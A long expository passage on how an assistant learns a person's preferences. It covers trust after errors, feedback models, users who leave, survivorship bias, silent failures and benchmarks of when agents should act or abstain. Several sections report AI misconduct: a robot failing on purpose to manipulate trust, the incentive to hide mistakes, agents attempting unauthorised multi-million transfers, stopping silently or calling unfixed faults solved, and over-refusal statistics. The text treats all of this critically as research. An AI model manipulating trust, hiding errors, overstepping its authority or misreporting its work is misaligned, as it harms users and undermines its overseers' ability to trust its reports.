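The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured trust at different times. If people rate a system repeatedly, an early mistake can lower many ratings. A single rating at the end, as in the study by Freel and colleagues, gives the latest events more influence.

The studies also differed in how many mistakes people saw. The experts in the insect study saw 21 wrong labels in a row, so they had good reason to think the classifier was useless. The people in the robot study saw one failure and then saw the robot succeed at the same task, which is strong evidence that it can do that task. A correct label on a butterfly is much weaker evidence that a classifier can now recognise a spider. Wald and colleagues started every task with three good trials, so their results show how people react to mistakes after a good start, but not to mistakes at the beginning.

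How serious the mistake is probably matters too. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed less severe than the feeding errors. In the other studies, people risked at most a little time or money, and none of the experiments destroyed anything they owned. If the desk assistant boxes papers the person wanted, it can bring them back and do better with the next pile, as the robot did when it picked up the bottle on its second try. It can't bring back a shredded contract, so these studies probably make recovery look easier than it would be after a mistake like that.

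### Why the same act earns praise or blame

Trust also changes how much feedback the assistant gets. If the assistant files a pile of papers and nobody complains, it probably handled them correctly, but the silence is weaker evidence if a run of early successes has made the person less watchful. An assistant that ignores this will become too confident because it started well.

The meaning of feedback can change as well. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a yellow square while avoiding green ones. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from punishment (−50) to reward (+50).

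The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, it walked through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. People gave the first step of that round these scores:

| Route in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
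| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Roundabout | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had improved, and to punish the same step if it had failed to improve or had got worse. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total to expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the learner's usual behaviour.

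For a single pile on the desk, Q is just the payoff of the action. If the person judges boxing by comparing it with what they expect the assistant to do, their feedback should be in proportion to these numbers:

| What the person expects the assistant to do | Advantage of boxing if the pile is junk | Advantage of boxing if they want it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pile | +6 | −2 |
| Box it | 0 | 0 |
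| Shred it | −4 | +98 |

The last row shows how an early mistake can reverse the meaning of praise. Suppose the assistant shredded a pile the person wanted in its first week, so the person now expects it to shred everything. It boxes the next pile, which it thinks is junk with probability 0.8, and the person praises the assistant. Assume feedback has the right sign 90% of the time.

An assistant that treats praise as a judgment of boxing alone would reason that boxing is good only for junk, and would raise its probability that the pile is junk to 0.97, just high enough for it to shred the papers. An assistant that also considers what the person expected would realise that they are probably relieved because they want the papers. Its probability would fall to 0.31, and shredding would then lose 66 on average.

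The dog experiment also shows that the advantage model is only approximate. An action that repeats the usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people gave the repeated roundabout route −18.3. They apparently also compared the dog with the behaviour they were trying to teach. If the desk assistant considers the two readings of praise equally likely, it learns nothing from the praise, and its belief should stay at 0.8 until it gets better evidence.

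### Learning from relative feedback

Several earlier programs assumed that a person's feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves. One of them, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the one with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can make a robot unlearn correct behavior. They used many quick rewards to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it one small reward for this, it moved forward.

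The small reward had lowered the robot's estimate for staying still. Suppose the estimates were 10 for staying and 6 for moving forward. If the program averages a reward of 1 equally with the old estimate for staying, that estimate drops to 5.5, and moving forward now has the higher estimate.

Their own method, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly:

Δw = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

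The adjustable numbers w determine the policy π, f is the feedback and α sets the size of each change. Moving w along the gradient ∇π makes action a more likely, so any praise makes the action more likely and any criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(a | s) keeps the method from favoring common actions just because they receive feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the method settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

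When feedback reflects the advantage, Q minus V, a person can give less praise as the learner improves. Once the learner nearly always chooses the best action, V is almost equal to Q, so the advantage and the expected praise approach zero. A learner that mistook less praise for displeasure might abandon a habit just after getting it right. The person can also praise a half-right action at first and criticise it later, when the learner can do better.

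In a test on a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three. One of the researchers did all the training and knew how to give useful feedback, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with ordinary users.

COACH also doesn't estimate θ or the probability that a pile is junk, so it can't compare a small gain from shredding with a large possible loss. An assistance-game assistant could use the same idea in its human model by making the probability of praise depend on both θ and the behaviour the person expects. It would then have to estimate those expectations, which may be out of date. Someone who has been away for a week may still judge the assistant by what it did before they left.

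### Repairing an early mistake

A robot's apology appears to improve people's view of its manner more than their view of its competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, fetching blocks and counting bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the fetching task, trust on a 100-point scale was 76.5 after a success, 57.0 after a failure and 65.6 after the apology. This means 44% of the lost trust returned after the apology, compared with 38% in the counting task.

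In the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Every participant received an apology, so the study can't show how much trust would have returned without one.

There is weaker evidence that explanations repair trust. In the kitchen study, explanations did not remove the effect of seeing the system's strengths or weaknesses first. Students predicted the system's output correctly about 60% of the time with or without explanations, but those who had explanations were more confident. Freel and colleagues cite research in which explanations did little to restore trust after a social robot's error had serious consequences. Signals about how well a robot is working may still help people decide when to rely on it. In the experiment Yanco summarises, such signals did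 not change trust, but they helped operators divide control better between themselves and the robot. The signals also increased workload, so Yanco recommends giving them only when the robot is failing.

The best evidence is for visible correction. In the study by Violette and colleagues, the robot failed and then succeeded twice, without apologizing or explaining. Right after seeing only the failure, 3% of people mentioned past success as a reason to bet on the robot. After the two successes, 62% of the same people did. Violette and colleagues also cite research in which such corrections worked best when the robot made them automatically. On this evidence, an assistant that has boxed the wrong papers should bring them back without waiting for a complaint, then handle the next similar pile correctly where the person can see it.

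The order of the work can also make an early mistake less harmful. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a table-clearing robot that estimates how much a person trusts it and uses that estimate to plan. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, it built trust by moving low-risk objects first. The desk assistant could do the same by starting with the mugs. But success with mugs is little evidence of how well it handles papers, and the students who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much.

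The table-clearing robot sometimes failed on purpose to adjust people's trust. A person who found out would have good reason to doubt everything else it did. Freel and colleagues warn of a similar manipulation, in which a designer arranges results so that a session ends well. An assistant can correct excessive trust more honestly by telling the person which piles it is unsure about.

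## Planning for a person who may leave

The people in the trust experiments had agreed to finish them, but someone using an assistant at home or at work can stop at any time. The assistant can then no longer help that person or get more evidence about what they want.

Suppose the desk assistant's future help is worth 50 to the person, and each mistake they notice carries a 20% chance that they leave for good. Every visible mistake then loses a further 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average. Boxing a wanted pile loses 12 instead of 2, and shredding one loses 110 instead of 100. The choices are now worth:

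- Leave: 0
- Box: 6p − 12(1 − p) = 18p − 12
- Shred: 10p − 110(1 − p) = 120p − 110
- Ask: 10p − 3

Boxing is now never the best choice. The assistant should leave the pile alone below p = 0.3, ask from 0.3 to about 0.97, and shred the pile above that. At p = 0.8, boxing is worth 2.4 and asking is worth 5. Any chance above about 1.1% that the person leaves after a mistake is enough to rule out boxing, because without departures boxing was never more than 0.4 ahead of the next best choice.

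This assumes that questions never drive anyone away. If they do, the box comes back:

| Chance that a question drives the person away | Leave | Ask | Box | Shred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.97 | Never | Above 0.97 |
| 5% | Below 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.96 | Above 0.96 |
| 10% | Below 0.67 | Never | 0.67 to 0.96 | Above 0.96 |

Before the calculation included the chance that the person might leave, the assistant boxed piles it was unsure about and asked about those that were probably junk. In the second row, it asks about the piles it is unsure about and boxes those that are probably junk, because wrongly boxing a pile is now a much more serious mistake.

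The calculation adds 10 only for mistakes the person notices, so an assistant could gain by hiding them, and a designer has to rule that out separately. The 50 must also measure what the help is worth to the person, which may differ from what the person is worth to the company. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app whose revenue can conflict with its users' satisfaction. In the model, users who leave may come back, but they are less likely to return than they would have been to stay. Making users harder to win back lowers the app's revenue, but it can increase use because the app then has a stronger incentive to keep them satisfied.

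### Leaving without warning

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) shows that starting gently and becoming bolder as long as the person stays can be a mistake. In its model, a platform chooses a level x in each round, such as how many emails to send. The person has a hidden limit θ. If x is within the limit, the platform earns r(x), and if x exceeds it, the person leaves forever. The platform knows only F, the distribution of limits across people.

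If a person's limit never changes, the best plan is to use the same level in every round, the x that maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)), which is the reward times the chance that the person stays. Suppose the reward equals x, limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The best level is then 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. Starting at 0.3 for one round and then moving to 0.5 is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.46. People whose limit is between 0.3 and 0.5 still leave, one round later, and everyone with a higher limit produces less reward in the first round. The platform learns nothing useful from starting lower, because it only finds out that a level is too high when the person leaves.

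A constant level is also best if the limit is redrawn each round, as it might be for someone whose patience depends on the day. But the best level is lower, about 0.24 in the same example, because a level that was safe in one round may no longer be safe in the next.

Learning becomes worthwhile when people sometimes give a warning. In a second version, a person may stay after the platform exceeds their limit, and the platform sees that it went too far. The best policy then narrows down the limit by raising and lowering the level, but stops before finding it exactly. If people are equally likely to stay or leave after each excess, someone with a limit of 0.9 never gets a level close to 0.9. In Johari and Schmit's numerical results, the platform should start above the constant level of 0.5 when people rarely leave after an excess, and below it when they usually leave and the future matters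 a lot.

A platform with many users can accept poor results with the first few to learn how to treat the rest. In a simulation with 2,000 users, one program used the first 110 to find out where their limits lay, earned no reward from them, and then used one level for everyone else. It lost less reward than two programs that kept adjusting, partly because it was given the reward function and they weren't. An assistant with one owner can't use this approach because it has no earlier users to learn from.

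### Different kinds of people

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, consider a service that recommends one category of item at a time. A user who dislikes an item may leave. If all users are alike, the service should always recommend the category with the highest value of

P / (Λ(1 − P))

where P is the chance that the user likes an item and Λ is the chance that they leave after disliking one. This is the expected number of liked items before the user goes. A category that pleases people 70% of the time and loses 10% of those it disappoints scores 23. One that pleases 90% but loses 60% of the disappointed scores 15. So the option people like most often can be the wrong one if its failures offend them.

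When users belong to different types that the service can't see, sticking to one category can do worse than switching. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the best policy recommends category 2 for the first seven rounds and then category 1 to anyone still there, because each liked item makes it more likely that the user is of the type that prefers category 1. A service that can't switch categories for a user therefore has regret that grows in proportion to the number of users, though the loss per user can be tiny. Compared with the best policy, the better fixed category loses about 12 liked items per million users, and the worse one loses about 17,000. Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that, with two types, two categories and users who leave at the first disappointment, a fixed category is optimal in two of the three possible patterns of taste.

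Choosing the wrong fixed category can be far more harmful. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, give an example in which half the users are of type A and half of type B, and everyone leaves after the first item they dislike. A safe category pleases type A 79% of the time and type B 81%. A bold one pleases type A 95% of the time and type B only 10%. Here is what happens to 1,000 users under each:

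| Round | Users present, bold | Share of type A | Approval | Users present, safe | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 52.5% | 1,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 525 | 90% | 87% | 800 | 80% |
| 3 | 456 | 99% | 94% | 640 | 80% |
| 6 | 387 | 100% | 95% | 328 | 80% |

The safe category looks much better for the first few rounds, but by the sixth it has fewer users left. Over the whole relationship, users like an average of about 9.6 items each with the bold category and 4.0 with the safe one. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the gap between the best policy and one that always picks the item most likely to please can be arbitrarily large.

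The average doesn't show how much worse the bold category is for users of type B, who get 4.3 liked items from the safe category and only 0.1 from the bold one. If an assistant has a single owner, opening with the bold category gives it about an even chance of keeping that person.

Asking users what they want would work better than either opening if enough of them tolerate the question. A service that knew each user's type would average 11.6 liked items, so asking at the start beats the bold opening unless the question drives away more than about 18% of users. Keinan and Ben-Porat's service can't ask, but in their simulations the best policy sometimes began with items users would probably like and moved to riskier ones later.

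### Experimenting while the person is pleased

In Yang, Liu and Ying's *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022), the risk of leaving depends on how the person liked the last item as well as the present one. Leaving ends only the current visit, and the service keeps what it has learned for the next. The service gives each option a score and picks the highest:

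score = average liking so far ± √(log t / 2N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and N is how many times the service has tried the option. The sign is plus if the person liked the last item and minus if they didn't.

Suppose that after 100 rounds, the service has tried one option 90 times, with an average of 0.80, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.75. If the person liked the last item, the scores are 0.96 and 1.23, so the service tries the less familiar option. If the person disliked it, the scores are 0.64 and 0.27, so the service returns to the familiar option.

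The reason for the rule is clearest for a person who leaves after two disappointments in a row. If the best option pleases them 90% of the time and another pleases them 80%, choosing the second once means 1 fewer liked item on average if the last item pleased them, and 10 fewer if it disappointed them. Yang and colleagues prove that the regret from their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. In simulations of 20,000 visits, their method had lower regret than the standard one, which always adds the bonus.

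The rule holds only if a poor choice does more harm after a disappointment than after a success. If a disappointed person will leave after the next item whatever it is, the service should experiment then instead. Everyone in this model comes back, so we can learn little from it about a person who leaves for good. Still, the rule is a sensible habit for the desk assistant, which should try a new filing order the day after it did some filing the person liked, not the day after it misplaced a bill.

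### Learning from those who remain

In the table of 1,000 users, approval of the bold category rises from 52.5% to 95% because the people the service disappointed have left. The service never changes what it does, but anyone who judged it by its current users would think it had learned their tastes.

*Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on ranking and decision systems, splits this kind of bias into parts. For a system's average prediction error among the people who remain, the formula is

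Σ p_b r_b + Σ (p′_b − p_b) r_b + Σ p′_b (r′_b − r_b)

Each sum runs over groups b. Group b's share of people is p_b before anyone leaves and p′_b afterward, and its average error is r_b before and r′_b afterward. The first sum is the error for everyone who started. The second comes from the changed mix of groups, and the third from changes in who remains within each group.

The same calculation applies to approval. In the second round of the table, the first sum is 52.5%, and the second, which comes from the changed mix, adds about 34 points. The third is zero because the example treats everyone of one type as identical. Real people of one type differ, and those who stay after a bad experience are probably the more patient ones. A designer who kept records of the original mix could correct for the second sum, but couldn't work out the third from data on the people who stayed.

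If the assistant bases its starting belief about new users on earlier users, the bias carries over to the new ones. Consider again the keepers, the 10% of users who want almost every pile. Suppose the assistant boxes every pile, and each time it boxes one the user wanted, the user leaves with probability 0.2. After ten piles, 78% of ordinary users remain but only 13% of keepers, so keepers make up 1.8% of the remaining users instead of 10%.

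A new person then turns out to want the first two piles. An assistant with the original figures would be 87% sure that this person is a keeper, and would still leave the next pile alone. One that learned from the remaining users would be only 52% sure. It would put the chance that the next pile is junk at 46%, which is high enough for it to box the pile or ask about it.

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system keeps retraining on whoever turns up. In its model, people visit more often when the system serves them well and less often when it doesn't, so a badly served group supplies less and less of the training data. If the majority's share of users is above a certain threshold, the system drifts towards serving only the majority. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so a system that had equal numbers of both kinds of user lost one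 of them. In another, both groups visited more at first, and then one began to fall away, so early growth in both groups doesn't mean that both will stay.

The same paper has some of the best field evidence. In logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using it for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This data is observational, so part of the gap could come from other differences between the groups. In the paper's experiments, making the system's error rates equal for both groups reduced the drift.

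It is less clear whether better treatment keeps neglected people from leaving in practice. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an online experiment in which a job-matching platform directed more attention to users it had neglected. Among users the platform had never shown to employers, the odds of leaving were 0.845 times those in the comparison group. Among users it had shown more than 20 times, the odds were 1.013 times as high. This is the pattern one would hope for, but neither difference was statistically significant.

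### People who stay but stop correcting

A person may also stop correcting the assistant but keep using it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) found in surveys that putting up with unwanted recommendations made people less loyal, so a person who has stopped correcting the assistant may later leave.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those cases and clearly signaled one in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed. But most of the conversations had only one message from the user, so the user had no chance to object within the conversation. When longer conversations contained a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem in 50% of cases, which is a better estimate of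 how often people let a failure pass.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still silent. But each request was a single message with no reply from the user, so that silence is almost entirely a result of the study's design.

Less practised users are also less likely to signal that the assistant has failed. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least practised users, compared with 22.1% among highly practised ones, who push back and refine more. An assistant that learns from corrections therefore learns mostly from practised users.

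Suppose those rates applied to wrongly boxed piles. If the assistant boxes a pile that has a 0.8 probability of being junk and hears no objection, that probability rises to 0.95 for a practised user but only to 0.82 for a beginner. An assistant that used 0.95 for everyone would become confident fastest about beginners, whom it understands least, because they object less often.

### The cost of early caution

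Playing safe until the person is settled also has a risk, because an assistant that never experiments can get stuck on the wrong option even when the person's tastes are fixed. Suppose one filing layout suits the person on 80% of days and another on 60%. The assistant tries each once and then always uses the one with the better average. There is a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance that the better layout fails on its one trial and the worse one succeeds. The better layout's average then stays at zero, the other's never falls that low, and the assistant uses the wrong layout forever. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain substantially likely even after many initial trials.

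Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when a learner that never experiments can get stuck, for problems with a finite list of possible reward patterns. It can get stuck when there is a "decoy", a false account of the rewards in which an inferior option is the best one and gives the same reward as it does in reality. For example, "The tray is the best place for these letters" is a decoy if the drawer would be better but the tray works exactly as well as that account predicts. Using the tray for another year wouldn't reveal the error. If there is no decoy, learning how well an inferior option works is enough to show that it is inferior, and the learner's regret grows only logarithmically.

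Decoys are common in most of the problems studied. The main exception is problems where situations vary widely and a few shared parameters explain the rewards in all of them. An assistant that handles letters, receipts and drawings for the same person may then get enough variety without seeking it, while one that does the same job every day may not. The proofs show that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, but it can be very small.

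The more a trial could gain, the more risk the assistant should accept. Suppose the present layout is worth 1 a day, a new one is equally likely to be worth 1.2 or nothing, and a one-day trial would show which. If the person will use the assistant for 50 more days, the trial is worthwhile as long as a failure has less than an 18% chance of driving them away. With only 10 days left, the limit is 11%. At the 20% risk in the desk example, the assistant should not try the new layout in either case. But if the new layout might be worth 2 a day instead of 1.2, the trial is worthwhile unless a failure is certain to drive the person away.

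## Testing the assistant and deciding when it may act more freely

While an assistant is learning what a person wants, its designer should record the reward lost, the questions asked, the corrections the person made, the irreversible errors, and the time and effort the person spent. Combining these into a single score can hide large differences between assistants.

Suppose two assistants each handle 100 piles, 80 of them junk. One, the asker, checks with the person about every pile and then does the right thing. The other, the guesser, never asks. It shreds 66 piles, including two the person wanted, and boxes the other 34, including 18 the person wanted. Answering a question takes half a minute, and fetching a box takes two minutes.

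| | Asker | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 500 | 500 |
| Regret against an assistant that knows θ | 300 | 300 |
| Questions | 100 | 0 |
| Piles the person had to fetch back | 0 | 18 |
| Wanted piles shredded | 0 | 2 |
| Person's time | 50 minutes | 36 minutes |

The totals match only because of the weights. The guesser's total falls to 300 if shredding a wanted pile loses 200 instead of 100, and the asker's falls to 300 if a question loses 5 instead of 3. Someone who keeps contracts on the desk and someone who hates interruptions should choose different assistants, but they can't tell which to choose from the total.

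Designers also need to track how these measures change over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the company's own staff using its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The fall alone could have meant that staff had stopped checking the agent's work.

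Irreversible errors are the hardest to measure because they should be rare. If an assistant has shredded 20 piles without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since an assistant with that rate would have a 5% chance of such a run.

### Regret when both sides are learning

An assistant that knows θ is a demanding standard, and it leaves out the person's part in making their wishes clear. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use assistance regret instead. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Over T rounds,

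assistance regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward they earned)

Here α is the share of the best pair's reward that the two are trying to match.

Suppose the person puts either a mug or an envelope on each pile, and the person and assistant score 1 point as a pair whenever the assistant treats the pile correctly. Either object can mean "shred this" if both follow the same convention, so the best pair scores 100 in 100 rounds. If the person and assistant score 70 while they work out a convention, their regret is 100 − 70 = 30 at α = 1 and 63 − 70 = −7 at α = 0.63.

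Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with proven limits on this regret, for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The difficulty is the number of policies. With ten possible preferences, and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. But once the assistant has a fixed response to each signal, the person can send the signal whose response they like best. This reduces the problem to choosing one response per signal so that as many preferences as possible have a good option.

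The algorithm first solves an easier version that allows fractions of a response, then randomly turns the fractions into definite choices. Suppose any of k options would satisfy a preference, and the easier version includes 1/k of each. The fractions add up to one whole option, but the chance that the random step picks none of the options can be as high as (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This approaches 1/e, or 37%, as k grows, so the algorithm can guarantee only the other 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless fast randomised methods exist for every problem in NP, a class that includes many hard scheduling and routing problems.

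The person and the assistant also have to coordinate. In the proof, the person runs an algorithm that plans for both of them and follows their own half of the plan, while the assistant has to learn its half from the rewards. Apart from a small extra term, the regret is at most the planner's regret plus the assistant's tracking regret, which is what the assistant loses compared with one that switches to the right responses as soon as the plan changes. Tracking regret grows like √(T × number of changes). The planner changes its plan about √T times, which gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). If the plan changed every round, the bound would grow as fast as T, and the assistant might never catch up.

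The person should change strategy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when they do. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each signal, and each learner allows for changes in the best response. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new plan, the assistant doesn't have to rediscover its half of the plan, and regret over T rounds grows only like T^(1/2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 per round, instead of 0.1 without the code.

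However, if the assistant and the person each have ten actions, the T^(3/4) limit includes a factor of 100, so it guarantees nothing until about 100 million rounds. The theorem also assumes that the assistant sees the reward, that no action affects later rounds, and that the person follows the planning algorithm. It allows preferences to change over time, but not in response to the assistant's actions, so it does not cover someone who becomes stricter after the assistant loses them a contract.

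### Tests that count both kinds of mistake

An assistant can avoid every irreversible error by doing nothing, so a test of caution must also penalise it for holding back when it should act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft, but in one version of the task a registry lists the 2025 draft as the approved one.

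An agent scores only if it gets both tasks in a pair right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

The test covered 17 models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. All of them are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models may do better. Some of the results were:

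| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 45% | 33% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tie for first but have opposite weaknesses, like the asker and the guesser. Most models ran each task once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so small gaps in the last column mean little.

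Models were no more reliable at holding back when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report, which is consistent with what Ji and colleagues found with shared systems. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent the problem, so missing the problem was not the usual cause of failure.

The scoring covers attempted actions as well as results. GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account that held $4,825.33. The transfers failed for lack of funds, so a test based only on the final balance would have counted these runs as safe. Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent stops without telling the user why. If silent stops counted as successes, Kimi K2.5's score would rise from 34% to 58%.

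Two numbers separate an agent's ability to tell the tasks apart from its general readiness to act:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the agent holds back when it should, F is how often it holds back when it should act, and z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. An agent with H = 80% and F = 20% has d′ = 1.7 and c = 0. A second agent with H = 50% and F = 5% has d′ = 1.6 and c = 0.8. The second agent is about as good at telling the tasks apart but needs much stronger evidence before it holds back. GPT-5.5 (d′ = 1.78, c = 0.47) and Opus 4.7 (d′ = 1.73, c = 0.01) differ in the same way.

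Adding a strict instruction to check each request and refuse when in doubt had opposite effects on different models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40% to 63% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 37% to 58%. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59% to 51% because it then carried out only 56% of the tasks it should have.

Coding agents show a similar problem when the right action is to change nothing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of software faults that somebody had already fixed. The test, FixedBench, covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. They made needless changes to working code in 35 to 65% of cases. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models:

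| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left fixed code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fault report only | 65% | 61% |
| Edit the code to deal with the fault | 57% | 37% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 66% | 48% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it or report that there is nothing to fix | 81% | 89% |

Checking alone was not enough. Sonnet recognised that the fault was already fixed about as often with the third instruction as with the fourth (80% and 81%), but it left the code alone much more often when the instruction said that this was acceptable. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort made no significant difference.

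The fourth instruction also made agents hold back too often. On 150 faults that an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 71% of cases with only the fault report and in 81% with the fourth instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77% and 94%. The low success rate is partly due to the difficulty of these faults, which the two models fixed only about a quarter of the time even in the original code. But an agent that can't fix a fault should say so instead of treating it as solved.

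### What simulated users cannot show

Many tests of assistants use a language model to play the person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more details at once, were more polite and complained less about mistakes. A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it imitated people.

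Simulated users also gave the agent better ratings. The survey asked about the number of questions and the effort of answering them, the most important measures for an assistant that is still learning. A language model can rate that effort, but answering questions doesn't interrupt its day or take up its time as it would for a person.

An automatic score isn't conclusive either. Among the conversations that the program had marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. They judged a third of those it had marked as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program checks whether the final database matches one expected result, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. Its result also doesn't distinguish between completing the task and correctly refusing a request that broke company policy. Some of the people judging the conversations may also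 have missed errors in the database.

Changing only the simulated user can change an agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They also tested the agent with real people on 18 tasks. Among Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a designer who relied on them would overlook some of the people the agent serves worst.

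On tasks where the agent failed in all five runs with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. Part of this gap probably comes from chance, because the researchers chose the tasks based on those five failures.

Even the real people in both studies were playing a part, with goals the researchers had given them. They had no lasting preferences for the agent to learn, and nothing of theirs was at risk. Simulated users are still useful for comparing many designs cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend then giving real people a smaller set of tasks and checking whether the agents' ranking stays the same. If an assistant learns preferences, people should test it on their own work for several weeks. That would also show whether their trust changes and whether they stop correcting the assistant or stop using it.

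### When to stop learning

The learning period can end when no plausible preference would change what the assistant does. The larger the possible loss, the less probable a preference must be before the assistant can ignore it. At p = 0.98, an answer about a single pile is worth 2, which doesn't justify the interruption, so the desk assistant can stop asking about that pile. If carrying off a mug that the person still wants loses 2, an answer that removes the same 2% doubt is worth only 0.04 per mug.

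Since one answer can settle many decisions, the assistant should stop asking altogether only when, for every question it could ask,

(number of decisions the answer would affect) × (average value of the answer for each) < cost of asking

At p = 0.98, the assistant should still ask if one answer would settle ten similar piles, because that answer is worth 20. It shouldn't ask about fifty mugs, since the answer is worth 2.

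A belief can also stop changing because the assistant no longer gets evidence that could change it, as when the assistant puts letters in the same tray every day. So before ending the period, the designer should check that the assistant has recently predicted the person's own choices correctly.

### Widening permission one kind of action at a time

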